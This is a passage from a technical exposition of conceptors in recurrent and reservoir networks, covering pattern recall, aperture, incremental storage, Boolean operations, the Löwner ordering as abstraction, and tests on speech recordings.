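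A state's position along a feature direction, such as one found by a linear probe, is a signed number. A conceptor covers many directions and doesn't distinguish the positive side of each from the negative. It also doesn't depend on individual units being meaningful, because rotating the state space rotates C with it and leaves the gains unchanged.

To compare two conceptors, Jaeger uses

$$\mathrm{sim}(A, B) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(AB)}{\lVert A \rVert\,\lVert B \rVert}$$

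which is 0 if the clouds occupy perpendicular sets of directions and 1 if the matrices are proportional. When Jaeger computed this measure from the correlation matrices instead, the sine waves and the five-step patterns had a similarity of about 0.6, although the activity of individual units looked completely different. The conceptors separated the two kinds of pattern much more clearly. This is probably because a few very long axes dominate R, whereas every well-filled axis has a gain near 1 in C.

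### Loading and recall

A conceptor can also control the network it describes. For this, the network must first be able to produce the pattern without input, and Jaeger calls the necessary training loading. Let W* be the original random weights. Ridge regression finds new weights W, as small as possible, such that

$$W x(n) \approx W^{*} x(n) + W_{in}\,p(n)$$

for the recorded states of all the patterns. The new weights then supply internally what the input used to supply. A second regression sets the output weights so that the output repeats the pattern.

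A network loaded with one pattern reproduces it without input. With several patterns loaded, its behaviour becomes unpredictable. Jaeger (2014), in *Conceptors*, a shorter informal account, attributes this to crosstalk between the patterns, which makes each of them unstable. To recall one, Jaeger inserts its conceptor into the update rule:

$$x(n+1) = C \tanh(W x(n) + b)$$

At every step, C damps the activity that lies outside the chosen pattern's cloud, before that activity can feed back into the next state.

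The main demonstration used a network of 100 units and four patterns: sine waves with periods of about 8.83 and 9.83 steps, a random pattern that repeated every five steps, and a slight variation of that random pattern. With an aperture of 10 and a random starting state, the network settled into the pattern whose conceptor was in use. The mean squared errors were 0.000033 and 0.000014 for the sine waves and 0.0040 and 0.0019 for the five-step patterns. The signals ranged between about −1 and 1, and the typical errors were 0.006, 0.004, 0.06 and 0.04. Jaeger measured the errors after shifting each output in time to best match the original pattern, because a conceptor doesn't specify where in its cycle a pattern starts.

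Recall is a causal test because only the conceptor C changes between runs, while the weights stay the same and the network receives no input. The experimenter can predict which pattern should appear. Runs with the other conceptors, and the run without one, serve as controls. If the predicted pattern appears, restricting the states to the region that C describes is enough to select that pattern.

In the driven network, the input selected the pattern, so the result does not show that the network was using that region to select patterns before the experimenter inserted C. The conceptor also contains only part of what is needed to reproduce a pattern, since the waveform depends on W and W_out. For the five-step patterns, a hard projection onto five directions is almost the same matrix as a large-aperture conceptor, so success does not prove that the gradual gains are the right description.

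Jaeger also tried mixing conceptors. When the conceptors for the two sine waves were combined as (1 − μ)C₁ + μC₂, the network produced sine-like output throughout the range of μ from −2 to 3, with periods from about 7.5 to 11.9 steps. This range of periods is more than four times as wide as the gap between the two training periods, so the network extrapolated well beyond them. In a larger demonstration, Jaeger stored 15 human movements, each a 61-dimensional signal, in a network of 1,000 units, and made smooth transitions by blending one movement's conceptor into the next over a simulated second.

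Blending is less reliable when the patterns are further apart. Pourcel, Goldmann and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive control of recurrent neural networks using conceptors*, loaded sine waves with periods of 20 and 35 steps. Over about half the range of mixtures, the oscillation died out and the network settled at a fixed point. Averaging may be the cause, because a direction that one conceptor keeps and the other removes gets a gain of only about one half, and the feedback loop applies that loss at every step. Also, the average of two conceptors is not generally the conceptor of the pattern in between.

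Pourcel and colleagues replaced the fixed mixture with a control loop. At each step, the loop updates an estimate of the network's current conceptor from the latest state, moves the estimate part of the way towards the target, and applies the result to the network. The loop improved interpolation, stabilised networks that had lost some of their units, and made them more robust to distorted input.

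### Choosing the aperture

Jaeger also tested the effect of aperture on a harder case, chaotic attractors. A chaotic attractor is a set of states through which a deterministic system moves without ever repeating itself exactly. Jaeger loaded a 500-unit network with signals from four standard examples, the Lorenz, Rössler, Mackey–Glass and Hénon systems, and recalled each with conceptors of different apertures. If the aperture was too small, the output lost the features that distinguished the attractors, and if it was too large, the network became over-excited. Apertures between 630 and 1,000 gave the best reproductions, which Jaeger judged by eye because two chaotic signals drift apart even when they come from the same attractor.

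With an aperture of 1,000, a direction with a mean squared activity of only one millionth already gets a gain of one half. The apertures that worked well spanned about one order of magnitude. Setting the smallest axes of R to zero before computing the conceptor widened this range to about three orders of magnitude (the cutoff could be one millionth, for example). This suggests that the directions with the least activity mainly made the network less stable.

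Jaeger also found a way to choose the aperture without looking at the output. Let z be the state before C acts on it and x the state afterwards. The attenuation, ⟨‖z − x‖²⟩/⟨‖z‖²⟩, is the fraction of the activity that the conceptor removes. As the aperture increased, the attenuation fell to a minimum, and recall was best near that minimum for the attractors and for the four simpler patterns. Jaeger offers no proof of this rule of thumb. The minimum shows where the conceptor and network fit together well, but the right aperture for reproducing a signal may not be the right one for explaining a concept to a person.

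### Storing patterns one at a time

Ordinary loading needs the recorded states of all patterns at once. Jaeger's incremental method adds patterns one by one and uses the quota to track how much space is left. It keeps a conceptor A for everything stored so far and updates it with a logical OR, which in effect pools the state clouds. The free space is F = I − A. The original weights W* stay fixed, and a second matrix D replaces the input, so that D x(n) ≈ W_in p(n). For each new pattern, the method adds weights to D, fitted only to the part of the new states in the free space, F x(n). The added weights therefore have almost no effect on states from earlier patterns.

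In the first demonstration, Jaeger stored 16 patterns, with periods between 3 and 15 steps, one at a time in a network of 100 units. Three were exact repeats and used no additional space. The quota rose with each new pattern and reached 0.99 at the last one. The network could not reproduce that pattern properly, but the earlier ones remained intact. The average error, as a fraction of the signal's typical size, was 0.078, compared with 0.063 when Jaeger loaded all the patterns at once. Most of the patterns stored one at a time had very small errors, and the last had a large one.

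For these patterns, the quota is easy to predict. A pattern that repeats every six steps produces six states, which generally point in six new directions, so it uses 0.06 of a 100-unit network. A second demonstration used 16 mixtures of two sine waves, all from one family. The first four used 0.52 of the space and the other twelve only another 0.26, because by then the network could already produce most of what the new patterns required. The quota of A is a useful measure because it counts only the directions that earlier patterns have not used.

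The method fails when patterns are unrelated and their gains tail off gradually. Each pattern then uses a little of every direction, so no direction is entirely free and new patterns interfere with old ones. Jaeger gets better storage by pushing every gain close to 0 or 1, which makes the conceptor nearly a hard projection. With that change, the network stored an alternating series of five-step patterns and sine mixtures with an average error of 0.094, compared with 0.19 for loading them all at once.

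Deleting a single pattern can also damage others that share its directions, because D doesn't record which patterns use each direction.

### Different clouds with the same conceptor

A conceptor depends on the states only through R, so two clouds with the same R have the same conceptor at every aperture. The simplest example is a cloud and its mirror image through the origin, because reversing the sign of a state x leaves xxᵀ, and therefore R, unchanged.

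The two-unit code for coloured shapes from the first table shows how serious this can be. Its two red states, (0.9, −0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), give

$$R_{red} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0.81 + 0.09 & -0.27 + 0.27 \\ -0.27 + 0.27 & 0.09 + 0.81 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

The blue states are the red ones with their signs reversed, so they give the same matrix. The two circles also give this matrix, as do the two squares. With α² = 10, the concepts "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" all have the same conceptor, which multiplies every state by 0.82. The weighted sum given earlier still recovers a state's colour, but these conceptors cannot.

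Clouds with different shapes can also share a conceptor. A ring of radius 0.95 passes through all four states, and points spread evenly around it also have R = 0.45 I. So does a solid disc with the same mean squared activity along each axis. It is therefore impossible to tell from the conceptor alone whether the network visits two points, a ring or a solid disc.

The mirror-image problem can also affect recall. In a tanh network without a bias, reversing the sign of every input eventually reverses the sign of every state. A pattern and its negative then have identical conceptors, so the network cannot be made to recall one rather than the other by changing the aperture. A non-zero bias, as in Jaeger's four-pattern network, breaks this symmetry. Another remedy is to append a constant 1 to every recorded state, which makes the average state part of R. "Red" and "blue" then have different conceptors,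 because their averages are (0.6, 0.3) and (−0.6, −0.3). The ring and the disc still have the same conceptor, because both averages are zero.

R also ignores the order of the states. Tsuchiyama, Mihana and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent time-series prediction via HyperReservoirs*, tested a case in which order and timing matter. They drove 120-unit reservoirs with the Rössler system at half speed and at one and a half times its normal speed. The system follows the same path at both speeds, but predicting its next value requires knowing how fast it is moving. The similarity between the two conceptors averaged 0.81 over three reservoirs. The normalised squared error was 0.011 with conceptors, 0.0047 when the network received the speed as an additional input, and 0.0006 with the team's own design, in which the speed changes the output weights. Using the wrong conceptor increased the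 error comparatively little. On the Lorenz and Rössler systems, which follow very different paths, conceptors did as well as the additional input, with errors of about 0.044 and 0.045.

Jaeger's two sine waves also differed only in speed, yet their conceptors selected the right one. A reservoir's state depends on earlier inputs, so a change of speed alters the shape of the cloud of states at least slightly. During recall, the network's own states drive it, and a slight difference can build up until one oscillation dominates. Tsuchiyama and colleagues supplied the true values of the system at every step, which probably prevented such a build-up. Their conceptors might also have done better with a lower aperture, since the best of the four they tried for the speed task was the lowest. Still, the comparison suggests that conceptors describe concepts better when the concepts differ in where their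 states lie than when they differ in how the states follow one another.

### Cost and cheaper variants

Each concept needs its own full conceptor, a matrix with N² entries for a network of N units. In *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Diagonal Conceptors*, de Jong (2021) puts the storage at 8 megabytes for a network with 1,000 units and 200 megabytes for one with 5,000. Multiplying a state by the matrix at each step also takes about N² operations. According to MINDS's *Conceptors for ruling nonlinear (neural) dynamics*, the Groningen research group that develops the method considers full conceptors too computationally demanding for most practical applications and has made less demanding versions a main theme of its work.

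A diagonal conceptor stores only one gain per unit, which takes 40 kilobytes for 5,000 units, but it cannot represent a cloud stretched at an angle to the unit axes. The earlier four-state cloud, whose two units were usually active with the same sign, had axes of length 0.36 and 0.04. With α² = 10, its full conceptor has gains of 0.78 and 0.29 along those axes. A diagonal conceptor gives both units a gain of 0.67 because they are equally active, so it does not capture the stretching.

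de Jong gets around this by changing the clouds. Before driving the network with a pattern, the method multiplies each unit's activity by a random factor chosen for that pattern, which moves overlapping clouds apart. It then computes the diagonal conceptor from the new states. On periodic patterns, chaotic attractors and human movements, diagonal conceptors matched the accuracy of full ones but were slightly less stable. As an explanation, however, a diagonal conceptor is weaker, because it describes states that the random factors helped to create and that the original network would not have visited.

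Jaeger had earlier proposed random feature conceptors. These project the N-unit state onto more than N random directions, multiply each result by its own gain, and project the results back. With 100 units and 500 random features, recall of the four patterns was about as accurate as with full matrices, though the aperture generally had to be set more carefully. Each pattern then requires 500 numbers, compared with 5,050 independent numbers in a full conceptor for 100 units. The gains for a pattern can also be stored as the connections from one additional neuron to the 500 features. Activating that neuron recalls the pattern, so a single unit can label a pattern spread over the whole network, as in a localist code.

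A network can even recall a pattern without a stored conceptor. In another of Jaeger's experiments, a 200-unit network loaded with five sine mixtures received one of them as a cue for 30 steps and built a rough conceptor from its own states. The network then ran without input for 10,000 steps while the conceptor continued to adapt to the states it helped produce. The normalised error fell from about 0.4 after the cue to about 0.08, even with noise as strong as the signal. The adaptation drives many of the conceptor's weak gains to zero, which removes the noise in the corresponding directions.

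## Logical operations on conceptors and the ordering of concepts

Jaeger's incremental storage scheme used OR to merge the conceptors of the stored patterns and NOT to find the free space. With AND as well, an analyst can build new conceptors from old ones without returning to the recorded states. The same operations lead to an ordering in which one conceptor counts as a more general concept than another.

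### NOT, AND and OR

For conceptors C and B whose gains all lie strictly between 0 and 1, Jaeger arrives at

$$\neg C = I - C, \qquad C \wedge B = (C^{-1} + B^{-1} - I)^{-1}, \qquad C \vee B = \neg(\neg C \wedge \neg B)$$

where ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for NOT, AND and OR. The formula for OR is De Morgan's rule from ordinary logic: a thing is red or round exactly when it is not both non-red and non-round.

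The earlier two-unit cloud, with R = diag(1, 0.1) and α² = 10, has the conceptor C = diag(0.909, 0.5). Swapping the two gains gives B = diag(0.5, 0.909), the conceptor of a cloud with most of its activity on the second unit. For C AND B, the inverse gains on the first unit are 1.1 and 2, so the combined gain is 1/(1.1 + 2 − 1) = 0.476. For C OR B, the negated gains on the first unit are 0.091 and 0.5, with inverses 11 and 2. Their AND is 1/(11 + 2 − 1) = 1/12, and negating that gives 0.917. The second unit has the same AND and OR gains.

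| Conceptor | Gain on unit 1 | Gain on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| NOT C | 0.091 | 0.500 |
| C OR B | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| C AND B | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| C OR C | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| C AND C | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| C AND NOT C | 0.090 | 0.333 |

The pattern is easier to see in the ratio s/(1 − s), where s is the gain on an axis. This ratio equals α²σ, where α is the aperture and σ is the activity on that axis. C has ratios of 10 and 1 on the two axes, and B has 1 and 10. OR adds the ratios, which gives 11 on both axes and a gain of 11/12. NOT inverts each ratio, as if the cloud's weak directions had become its strong ones. AND inverts the ratios, adds them and inverts the sum.

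When the axes of C and B differ, OR pools their state clouds by adding the whole correlation matrices, so C OR B is the conceptor of R_C + R_B, not of their average. If an analyst instead combined the two clouds in equal parts and computed R from the combined states, the mean squared activity would be 0.55 on each unit and the gains would be 0.846, which is less than C's own gain on the first unit. Doubling the activity to 1.1 gives Jaeger's 0.917. For two clouds of equal size, OR is therefore equivalent to averaging them and then widening the aperture by a factor of √2. Jaeger has a separate formula for true averaging, meant for updating a conceptor with new states when the old states are no longer available.

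Scaling the apertures of two conceptors by the same factor before combining them with OR or AND gives the same result as combining them first and then scaling the aperture of the result by that factor. NOT reverses the change, so widening the aperture of C narrows that of NOT C.

The inverses in the formula for AND do not exist if some gains are exactly 0, so Jaeger replaces the zeros with a small number and lets it shrink towards zero. In the limit, AND keeps only directions that lie entirely within both conceptors' ranges, which can give odd results. Two different patterns that each repeat every five steps generally fill five directions each and share none, so the AND of their conceptors is exactly zero. This is true even of the random five-step pattern and its slight variation, whose clouds are almost the same.

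### Laws that hold and laws that fail

Several laws of Boolean logic hold exactly for conceptors. Conceptors joined only by OR, or only by AND, can be reordered and regrouped without changing the result. Negating a conceptor twice gives back the original, and both of De Morgan's laws hold. The zero matrix acts as "false" and the identity matrix I as "true", so C OR 0 = C, C AND I = C, C OR I = I, and C AND 0 = 0 for any conceptor C.

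Absorption, A AND (A OR B) = A, and distributivity, A AND (B OR D) = (A AND B) OR (A AND D), do not hold in general. Both fail, for example, in a single direction where A, B and D all have a gain of 0.5. A OR B and B OR D then each have a gain of 0.667, and combining either with A by AND gives a gain of 0.4. The right-hand side of each law has a gain of 0.5.

If every gain is exactly 0 or 1, absorption holds again, but distributivity can still fail. In a plane, let B keep only the horizontal direction, D only the vertical, and A only the diagonal between them. B OR D keeps the whole plane, so A AND (B OR D) is A. But A has no direction in common with B or with D, so (A AND B) OR (A AND D) is zero. Distributivity can therefore fail because the concepts' axes point in different directions, as well as because gains are gradual.

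Conceptors break two rules of ordinary logic. The first is that "bird or bird" covers exactly what "bird" covers, but C OR C is larger than C, with gains of 0.952 and 0.667, because OR counts the activity of the same cloud twice. The second is that nothing is both a bird and not a bird, but C AND NOT C has gains of 0.090 and 0.333 instead of zero. Most of this remainder lies in the second direction, because C and NOT C both have a gain of one half there.

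A conceptor therefore represents both which states it covers and how much activity they have in a single object, whereas a logical concept keeps the two separate. It behaves like a logical concept only where its gains are close to 0 or 1. At a gain of 0.99, C AND NOT C is 0.01 and C OR C is 0.995, so the error hardly matters, but at a gain of 0.5, anyone who reads OR and NOT in their everyday sense will draw wrong conclusions.

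### The Löwner ordering

To say that one conceptor is more general than another, Jaeger uses an ordering of symmetric matrices that Charles Loewner introduced in 1934. Humeniuk, Jarry-Bolduc and colleagues (2026), in *An algorithm to exactly compute minimal upper bounds in the Loewner order*, give two equivalent definitions. A ≤ B when B − A has no negative eigenvalue, or when

$$x^\top A x \le x^\top B x \quad \text{for every vector } x$$

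If C is a conceptor and x is a vector of length 1, xᵀCx measures how much of x remains in its original direction after multiplication by C. So A ≤ B means that B keeps at least as much as A in every direction, including directions that combine many units. Every conceptor lies between the zero matrix and the identity.

Comparing the matrices entry by entry does not work. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

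Every entry of B′ is larger than the corresponding entry of A, but the eigenvalues of B′ − A are 0.4 and −0.2, so neither matrix is below the other. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which the two units have equal and opposite values, where B′ keeps only 0.3 and A keeps 0.5. The ordering is partial, so some pairs have no order. C and B from the table are also unordered, because C keeps more on the first unit and B keeps more on the second.

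### Reading the order as abstraction

Jaeger proves that A ≤ B holds exactly when some conceptor D gives A OR D = B, and also exactly when some conceptor D gives B AND D = A. In the knowledge-representation systems of classical AI, one class counts as more abstract than another exactly when it can be formed by adding a further class to the other. "Vehicle", for example, is "car" together with all other vehicles. Jaeger therefore proposes the Löwner ordering as an abstraction ordering, in which A ≤ B means that A is the more specific concept.

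The proof is short when all gains are below 1. The conceptor formula can be written as C = I − (I + α²R)⁻¹. Inversion reverses the Löwner ordering, so a larger R gives a larger C, and at a common aperture A ≤ B holds exactly when R_A ≤ R_B. If A ≤ B, then R_B − R_A has no negative eigenvalues, so it is the correlation matrix of some possible cloud. The conceptor of that cloud is the D we need, because OR adds correlation matrices. Conversely, adding a cloud can never lower a conceptor. The statement about AND follows because NOT also reverses the order.

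The conceptors from the table form a small hierarchy, with the more general ones higher up:

```
                 I (1, 1)
                    |
          C OR B (0.917, 0.917)
             /             \
   C (0.909, 0.5)     B (0.5, 0.909)
             \             /
          C AND B (0.476, 0.476)
                    |
                 0 (0, 0)
```

OR with D = B takes C up to C OR B, and AND with D = diag(0.991, 0.524) takes C OR B back down to C. For example, on the second unit, 1/(1/0.917 + 1/0.524 − 1) = 0.5, which is C's gain.

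The theorem shows that the order and the operations are consistent with each other. It is weaker evidence that "higher" means "more general" in a sense a person would recognise, because a similar theorem holds for weights. One object is at most as heavy as another exactly when adding some weight, possibly zero, to the first makes them equal. The theorem also guarantees only that some matrix D satisfies the equation. No recorded cloud of states corresponds to diag(0.991, 0.524), and the network may never produce one.

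### Generality or signal strength

Widening a conceptor's aperture always moves it up the order. At α² = 100, the conceptor computed from the same states as C has gains of 0.990 and 0.909, which places it above C. It also lies above B, which is not comparable to C. Since widening the aperture has the same effect as scaling up every state by the same factor, a concept can appear more abstract merely because its signal was stronger. A conceptor also lies above its own negation if none of its gains is below one half. C meets this condition, so the ordering treats "not C" as a special case of C.

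If all concepts share the same aperture, the order between two conceptors depends only on their correlation matrices R, and changing the shared aperture does not affect it. Signal strength still matters, because the diagonal entries of R add up to the mean squared length of the states. If A is below B and the two differ, R_B − R_A has at least one positive eigenvalue and no negative ones, so the states of B must have a larger mean squared length. Therefore, if we rescale every cloud of states to the same mean squared length to rule out differences in strength, no two different conceptors are ordered.

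The same reasoning applies to a category and its members. If the analyst computes "bird" from the recorded states for all birds, its correlation matrix is a weighted average of the matrices for sparrows, penguins and the rest. Its mean squared length is also an average, so at least one kind of bird must have a mean squared length as large or larger. "Bird" therefore cannot lie above all its members unless they all have the same matrix. The averaged cloud for C and B, with gains of 0.846, is an example. Jaeger's OR does put the category above its members, but only because it adds the matrices. For k clouds of equal size, this has the same effect as averaging the matrices and multiplying the aperture by √k.

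The ordering is a better measure of generality when the gains are close to 0 or 1. Suppose two equally strong clouds fill separate directions with an activity of 1, and α² is 1,000. Each conceptor has a gain of 0.999 in its own directions. In the averaged cloud, the activity halves but the gain falls only to 0.998, so the category covers the directions of both members and its gain is just 0.001 too low for it to rank above them. With nearly hard conceptors, the order is close to a test of whether one set of directions contains another, and signal strength has little influence.

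### No least common generalisation

In a hierarchy of concepts, "sparrow" and "penguin" have many common generalisations, including "animal" and "thing", but one of them, "bird", lies below all the others. A partial order in which every pair has such a least upper bound, and also a greatest lower bound, is a lattice. The Löwner ordering is very far from being a lattice. Richard Kadison proved in 1951 that two self-adjoint operators, which generalise symmetric matrices, have a greatest lower bound only if one of them is below the other (Karn, 2019, *Orthogonality*). Multiplying by −1 reverses the ordering, so the same is true of least upper bounds.

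Kadison's theorem does not settle the question for conceptors, because it allows any symmetric matrix as a bound. Humeniuk and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the projections diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1). The identity and the matrix with 2 on the diagonal and √2 elsewhere are both upper bounds of these projections, and neither bound is below the other. But the second bound has an eigenvalue of about 3.4, so it is not a conceptor. Among conceptors, the identity is the least upper bound of the two projections.

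Physicists call the matrices between 0 and I "quantum effects" and use them to represent yes-or-no measurements that may be imprecise. *Remarks on infimum and maximal lower bounds* (Günther and Klotz, 2026) traces a series of papers on when two effects A and B have a greatest lower bound. Moreland and Gudder found the condition for matrices, and Ando extended it to operators. *Maximal lower bounds in the Löwner order* (Stott, 2016) gives a version in which a matrix derived from A must be comparable with one derived from B. If neither A nor B has an eigenvalue of zero, the derived matrices are A and B themselves. Applying NOT to this result shows that two conceptors with no gain of exactly 1 have a least upper bound, or least common generalisation, only if one is already above the other. Conceptors computed from recorded states at a finite aperture never have a gain of exactly 1.

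C and B therefore have no least common generalisation. The conceptor diag(0.909, 0.909) lies above both, and so does one with a gain of about 0.960 along the diagonal where the two units agree and 0.868 along the one where they disagree. Neither of these bounds lies above the other, and neither can be shrunk while staying above both C and B. Humeniuk and colleagues prove that an upper bound is minimal exactly when the directions on which it agrees with C and those on which it agrees with B together span the whole space. C OR B, whose gains are both 0.917, lies above the first bound but not the second, so it is a common generalisation but not a minimal one.

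Stott shows that if C − B has p positive and q negative eigenvalues, the minimal upper bounds of B and C form a family with pq dimensions. The family has one dimension in the two-unit example and 2,500 in a 100-unit network with equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. An analyst who wants a single parent for two concepts therefore has to adopt a convention, and OR is a simple one. Humeniuk and colleagues' algorithm reduces any upper bound, such as C OR B, to a minimal one in at most as many steps as there are units, but the result depends on the starting bound.

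A different convention, the generalised supremum, appears in *Vector lattices in synaptic algebras* (2016):

$$A \sqcup B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A + B + |A - B|\big)$$

Here |A − B| has the same axes as A − B, but each eigenvalue is replaced by its absolute value. For C and B, the formula gives diag(0.909, 0.909). However, the result may not be a conceptor. For two projections onto lines 45° apart, its largest eigenvalue is 1.21, and a conceptor's eigenvalues cannot exceed 1.

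Restricting the set of conceptors can restore the lattice. As Günther and Klotz note, projections form a lattice in which the least common generalisation of two projections keeps every direction in their combined span. Diagonal conceptors also form a lattice, because an analyst can compare them unit by unit and take the larger gain each time. *On a canonical lattice structure on the effect algebra* keeps all the matrices between 0 and I and changes the order instead. Its "spectral order" compares, for every threshold, the directions in which each matrix exceeds that threshold. This produces a lattice, but the condition is stricter than Löwner's, so even fewer pairs of concepts are comparable.

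### Noise and exact order

Few pairs of measured conceptors satisfy even the Löwner condition exactly. Suppose A scales the component of a state along one direction by 0.9 and removes the rest, while B does the same along a slightly tilted direction with a factor of 0.95. However small the tilt, some state perpendicular to B's direction is not quite perpendicular to A's. B removes this state completely but A keeps a trace of it, so A is not below B. Conceptors computed from two recordings of the same pattern can fail the condition in this way because sampling noise tilts their axes.

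More units make the problem worse, because a single negative eigenvalue of B − A breaks the order. As a rough guide, if each of 100 eigenvalues had a 99% chance of being non-negative and the chances were independent, all of them would be non-negative only 37% of the time. Looking for a hierarchy in recorded data therefore requires some tolerance for small negative eigenvalues, or a measure of how nearly one conceptor lies below another.

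### Two exact logics and a fuzzy one

Jaeger builds two formal logics on the exact ordering. Both follow the framework of institutions, which describes a logic by its symbols, its sentences, its models and the rule for when a sentence is true in a model. Mathematicians can use the extrinsic conceptor logic to reason about conceptors. It works like first-order logic, with names for conceptors of one fixed size, and can state, for example, that X AND Y is below X for all X and Y. Jaeger leaves open whether it has a complete set of proof rules. The intrinsic conceptor logic describes reasoning inside one agent, whose concepts change as it learns. In this logic, symbols have time stamps, and the concept "cow" refers to patterns of neural activity instead of a set of animals. An activity pattern satisfies a concept when the conceptor computed from the pattern is below the concept's conceptor.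 One concept then implies another exactly when its conceptor is below the other's, which a computer can check directly. Jaeger does not intend this logic to cover deliberate step-by-step reasoning, such as a chess novice's search through possible moves.

Implication in the intrinsic logic is the ordering itself, so it has the same peculiarities. C implies C OR C, but C OR C does not imply C. A conceptor whose gains are all at least one half is implied by its own negation. Tilting one axis slightly can make a true implication false.

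The logician Till Mossakowski has collaborated with Jaeger's group on logics for conceptors, according to MINDS. In *Towards Fuzzy Neural Conceptors*, Mossakowski, Diaconescu and Glauer (2019) develop a fuzzy logic in which both membership and subsumption (one concept lying below another) have degrees between 0 and 1.

The degree to which a state x belongs to a conceptor C can naturally be defined as xᵀCx divided by xᵀx. The state (1, 0) belongs to C to degree 0.909, (0, 1) to degree 0.5 and (1, 1) to degree 0.705. Membership in NOT C is always 1 minus membership in C. Membership in an OR depends on how the two matrices distribute their gains, as well as on the state's degree of membership in each. For example, (1, 1) also belongs to B to degree 0.705, but it belongs to C OR B to degree 0.917 and to C OR C only to degree 0.810. In standard fuzzy logics, including those behind logic tensor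 networks, the degrees of the parts alone determine the degree of the whole.

One way to measure the degree to which A is subsumed by B is to translate "every A is a B" into "everything is either not A or B", compute NOT A OR B with the conceptor operations, and take its smallest gain. When A and B are both C, this gives NOT C OR C, which has gains of 0.910 and 0.667, so C is subsumed by itself only to degree 0.667. A second way, from Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic, lowers the degree only where A keeps more of a state than B does. The degree is 1 minus the largest such excess over all states of length 1.

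| Claim | Degree from NOT A OR B | Degree from the largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| C is below C | 0.667 | 1 |
| C is below C OR B | 0.917 | 1 |
| C is below B | 0.524 | 0.591 |

By the measure in the middle column, C is more fully below its parent than below itself, because C's gain of one half leaves its own membership undecided, while the parent's higher gain settles it. This makes it a poor measure of hierarchy, though the result may be reasonable for vague concepts. The measure in the last column equals 1 exactly when the Löwner ordering holds and falls gradually as noise breaks the ordering. For the averaged category that missed its place by 0.001, it gives 0.999. However, it does not correct for signal strength, so a cloud with larger states still ranks higher.

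## Tests of conceptor hierarchies on speech and language

Noise breaks the exact ordering of conceptors, so the ordering's value as an explanation depends on how well a noise-tolerant version works on recorded data. Researchers have computed conceptors from reservoir responses to speech sounds and from language models' representations of words and opinions. Most of these experiments test the logical operations or the similarity measure, and few use the ordering.

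### Recognising nine speakers

Jaeger tested the conceptor operations NOT and OR on the Japanese Vowels dataset, which has 640 recordings of nine men saying the same two vowels one after the other. The task is to identify the speaker. He used 30 recordings per speaker for training and the other 370 for testing.

Each recording was a series of 12 acoustic measurements, which Jaeger resampled to four time steps and fed to a reservoir of only 10 units. He concatenated the four inputs and four reservoir states into one vector z of 88 numbers per recording, then computed a conceptor C_j from the 30 training vectors of each speaker j. The positive evidence that a new recording comes from speaker j is zᵀC_j z, which is large when z lies along directions that speaker j's training vectors occupy. For the negative evidence, Jaeger combined the conceptors of the other eight speakers with OR, negated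 the result, and substituted it for C_j in the same product, which is then large when z fits none of the other speakers. He also computed a combined score by rescaling both kinds of evidence to the range 0 to 1 and averaging them.

Over 50 random reservoirs, classifying by positive evidence alone gave 8.5 errors on average, negative evidence 5.9, and the combination 4.9. A linear classifier trained on the same vectors made 5.1 errors, so these conceptor results showed no clear advantage. Jaeger then added the test recording to each speaker's training examples in turn, to measure how well it would fit if it belonged to that speaker. The error counts for positive and negative evidence hardly changed, at 8.4 and 5.9, but the count for the combination fell to 3.4, an accuracy of 99.1%. The best result Jaeger knew of from other groups was about 4 errors.

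Negative evidence worked better than positive evidence, so NOT and OR preserve useful information about real recordings. They also make the system easy to extend, because adding a tenth speaker requires only that speaker's recordings and the nine finished conceptors. But 48 of the 88 numbers in z are the input itself, so the result is only partly about hidden states. It is also weak evidence about the ordering, because OR always produces a more general conceptor. "Any of the other eight speakers" therefore lies above each of the eight, whatever the recordings contain.

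### Trees of speakers and phonemes

Mossakowski and colleagues went on to build a hierarchy from recordings. According to Peters, in *Extracting Concepts From Neural Networks Using Conceptor-based Clustering*, they computed one conceptor per speaker from a network's responses to speech and grouped the conceptors by agglomerative clustering, using a graded form of the Löwner ordering to measure closeness. Agglomerative clustering starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left. It produces a tree from any data, including random numbers, so the tree is evidence only when compared with categories known in advance. Mossakowski and colleagues did not make this comparison. Speakers have no agreed taxonomy, but sex or dialect could have served as categories.

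Peters, a bachelor's student supervised by Pourcel and Jaeger, chose phonemes instead, because phoneticians already classify them. The TIMIT corpus contains recordings of 630 Americans reading ten sentences each, with a label for every speech sound. Peters cut the recordings into 241,225 segments, reduced each to ten time steps of 13 acoustic features, and merged the labels into 39 classes. Peters then fed the segments into a 100-unit reservoir.

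In a preliminary test, Peters applied Jaeger's positive and negative evidence to the 39 classes and classified 54% of the test segments correctly. Peters compares this with a chance level of 2.6%, but labeling every segment as silence, which is one of the classes, would score 22%. The best published accuracy on this corpus was 78.4%, from a method with much richer acoustic features.

The next experiment clustered segments without using their labels. Each run sorted 105 segments, 15 from each of seven phonemes, into seven clusters. The standard method, k-means, assigns each item to the nearest cluster average, recomputes the averages, and repeats until nothing changes. Peters ran it on the acoustic features and on the reservoir states. A third version replaced each cluster average with a positive and a negative conceptor, and a fourth mixed the two kinds of distance. The table gives two scores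 for each version. Normalised mutual information measures how much information the clusters give about the true phonemes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The second score measures how accurately a conceptor classifier labels new segments after being trained on the clusters, with each cluster matched to one phoneme.

| Clustering | Mutual information | Accuracy on new segments |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic features, k-means | 0.488 | 0.459 |
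| Reservoir states, k-means | 0.468 | 0.455 |
| Reservoir states, conceptors | 0.488 | 0.472 |
| Reservoir states, mixed | 0.465 | 0.455 |
| Random clusters | 0.087 | 0.251 |
| True phoneme labels | 1.000 | 0.700 |

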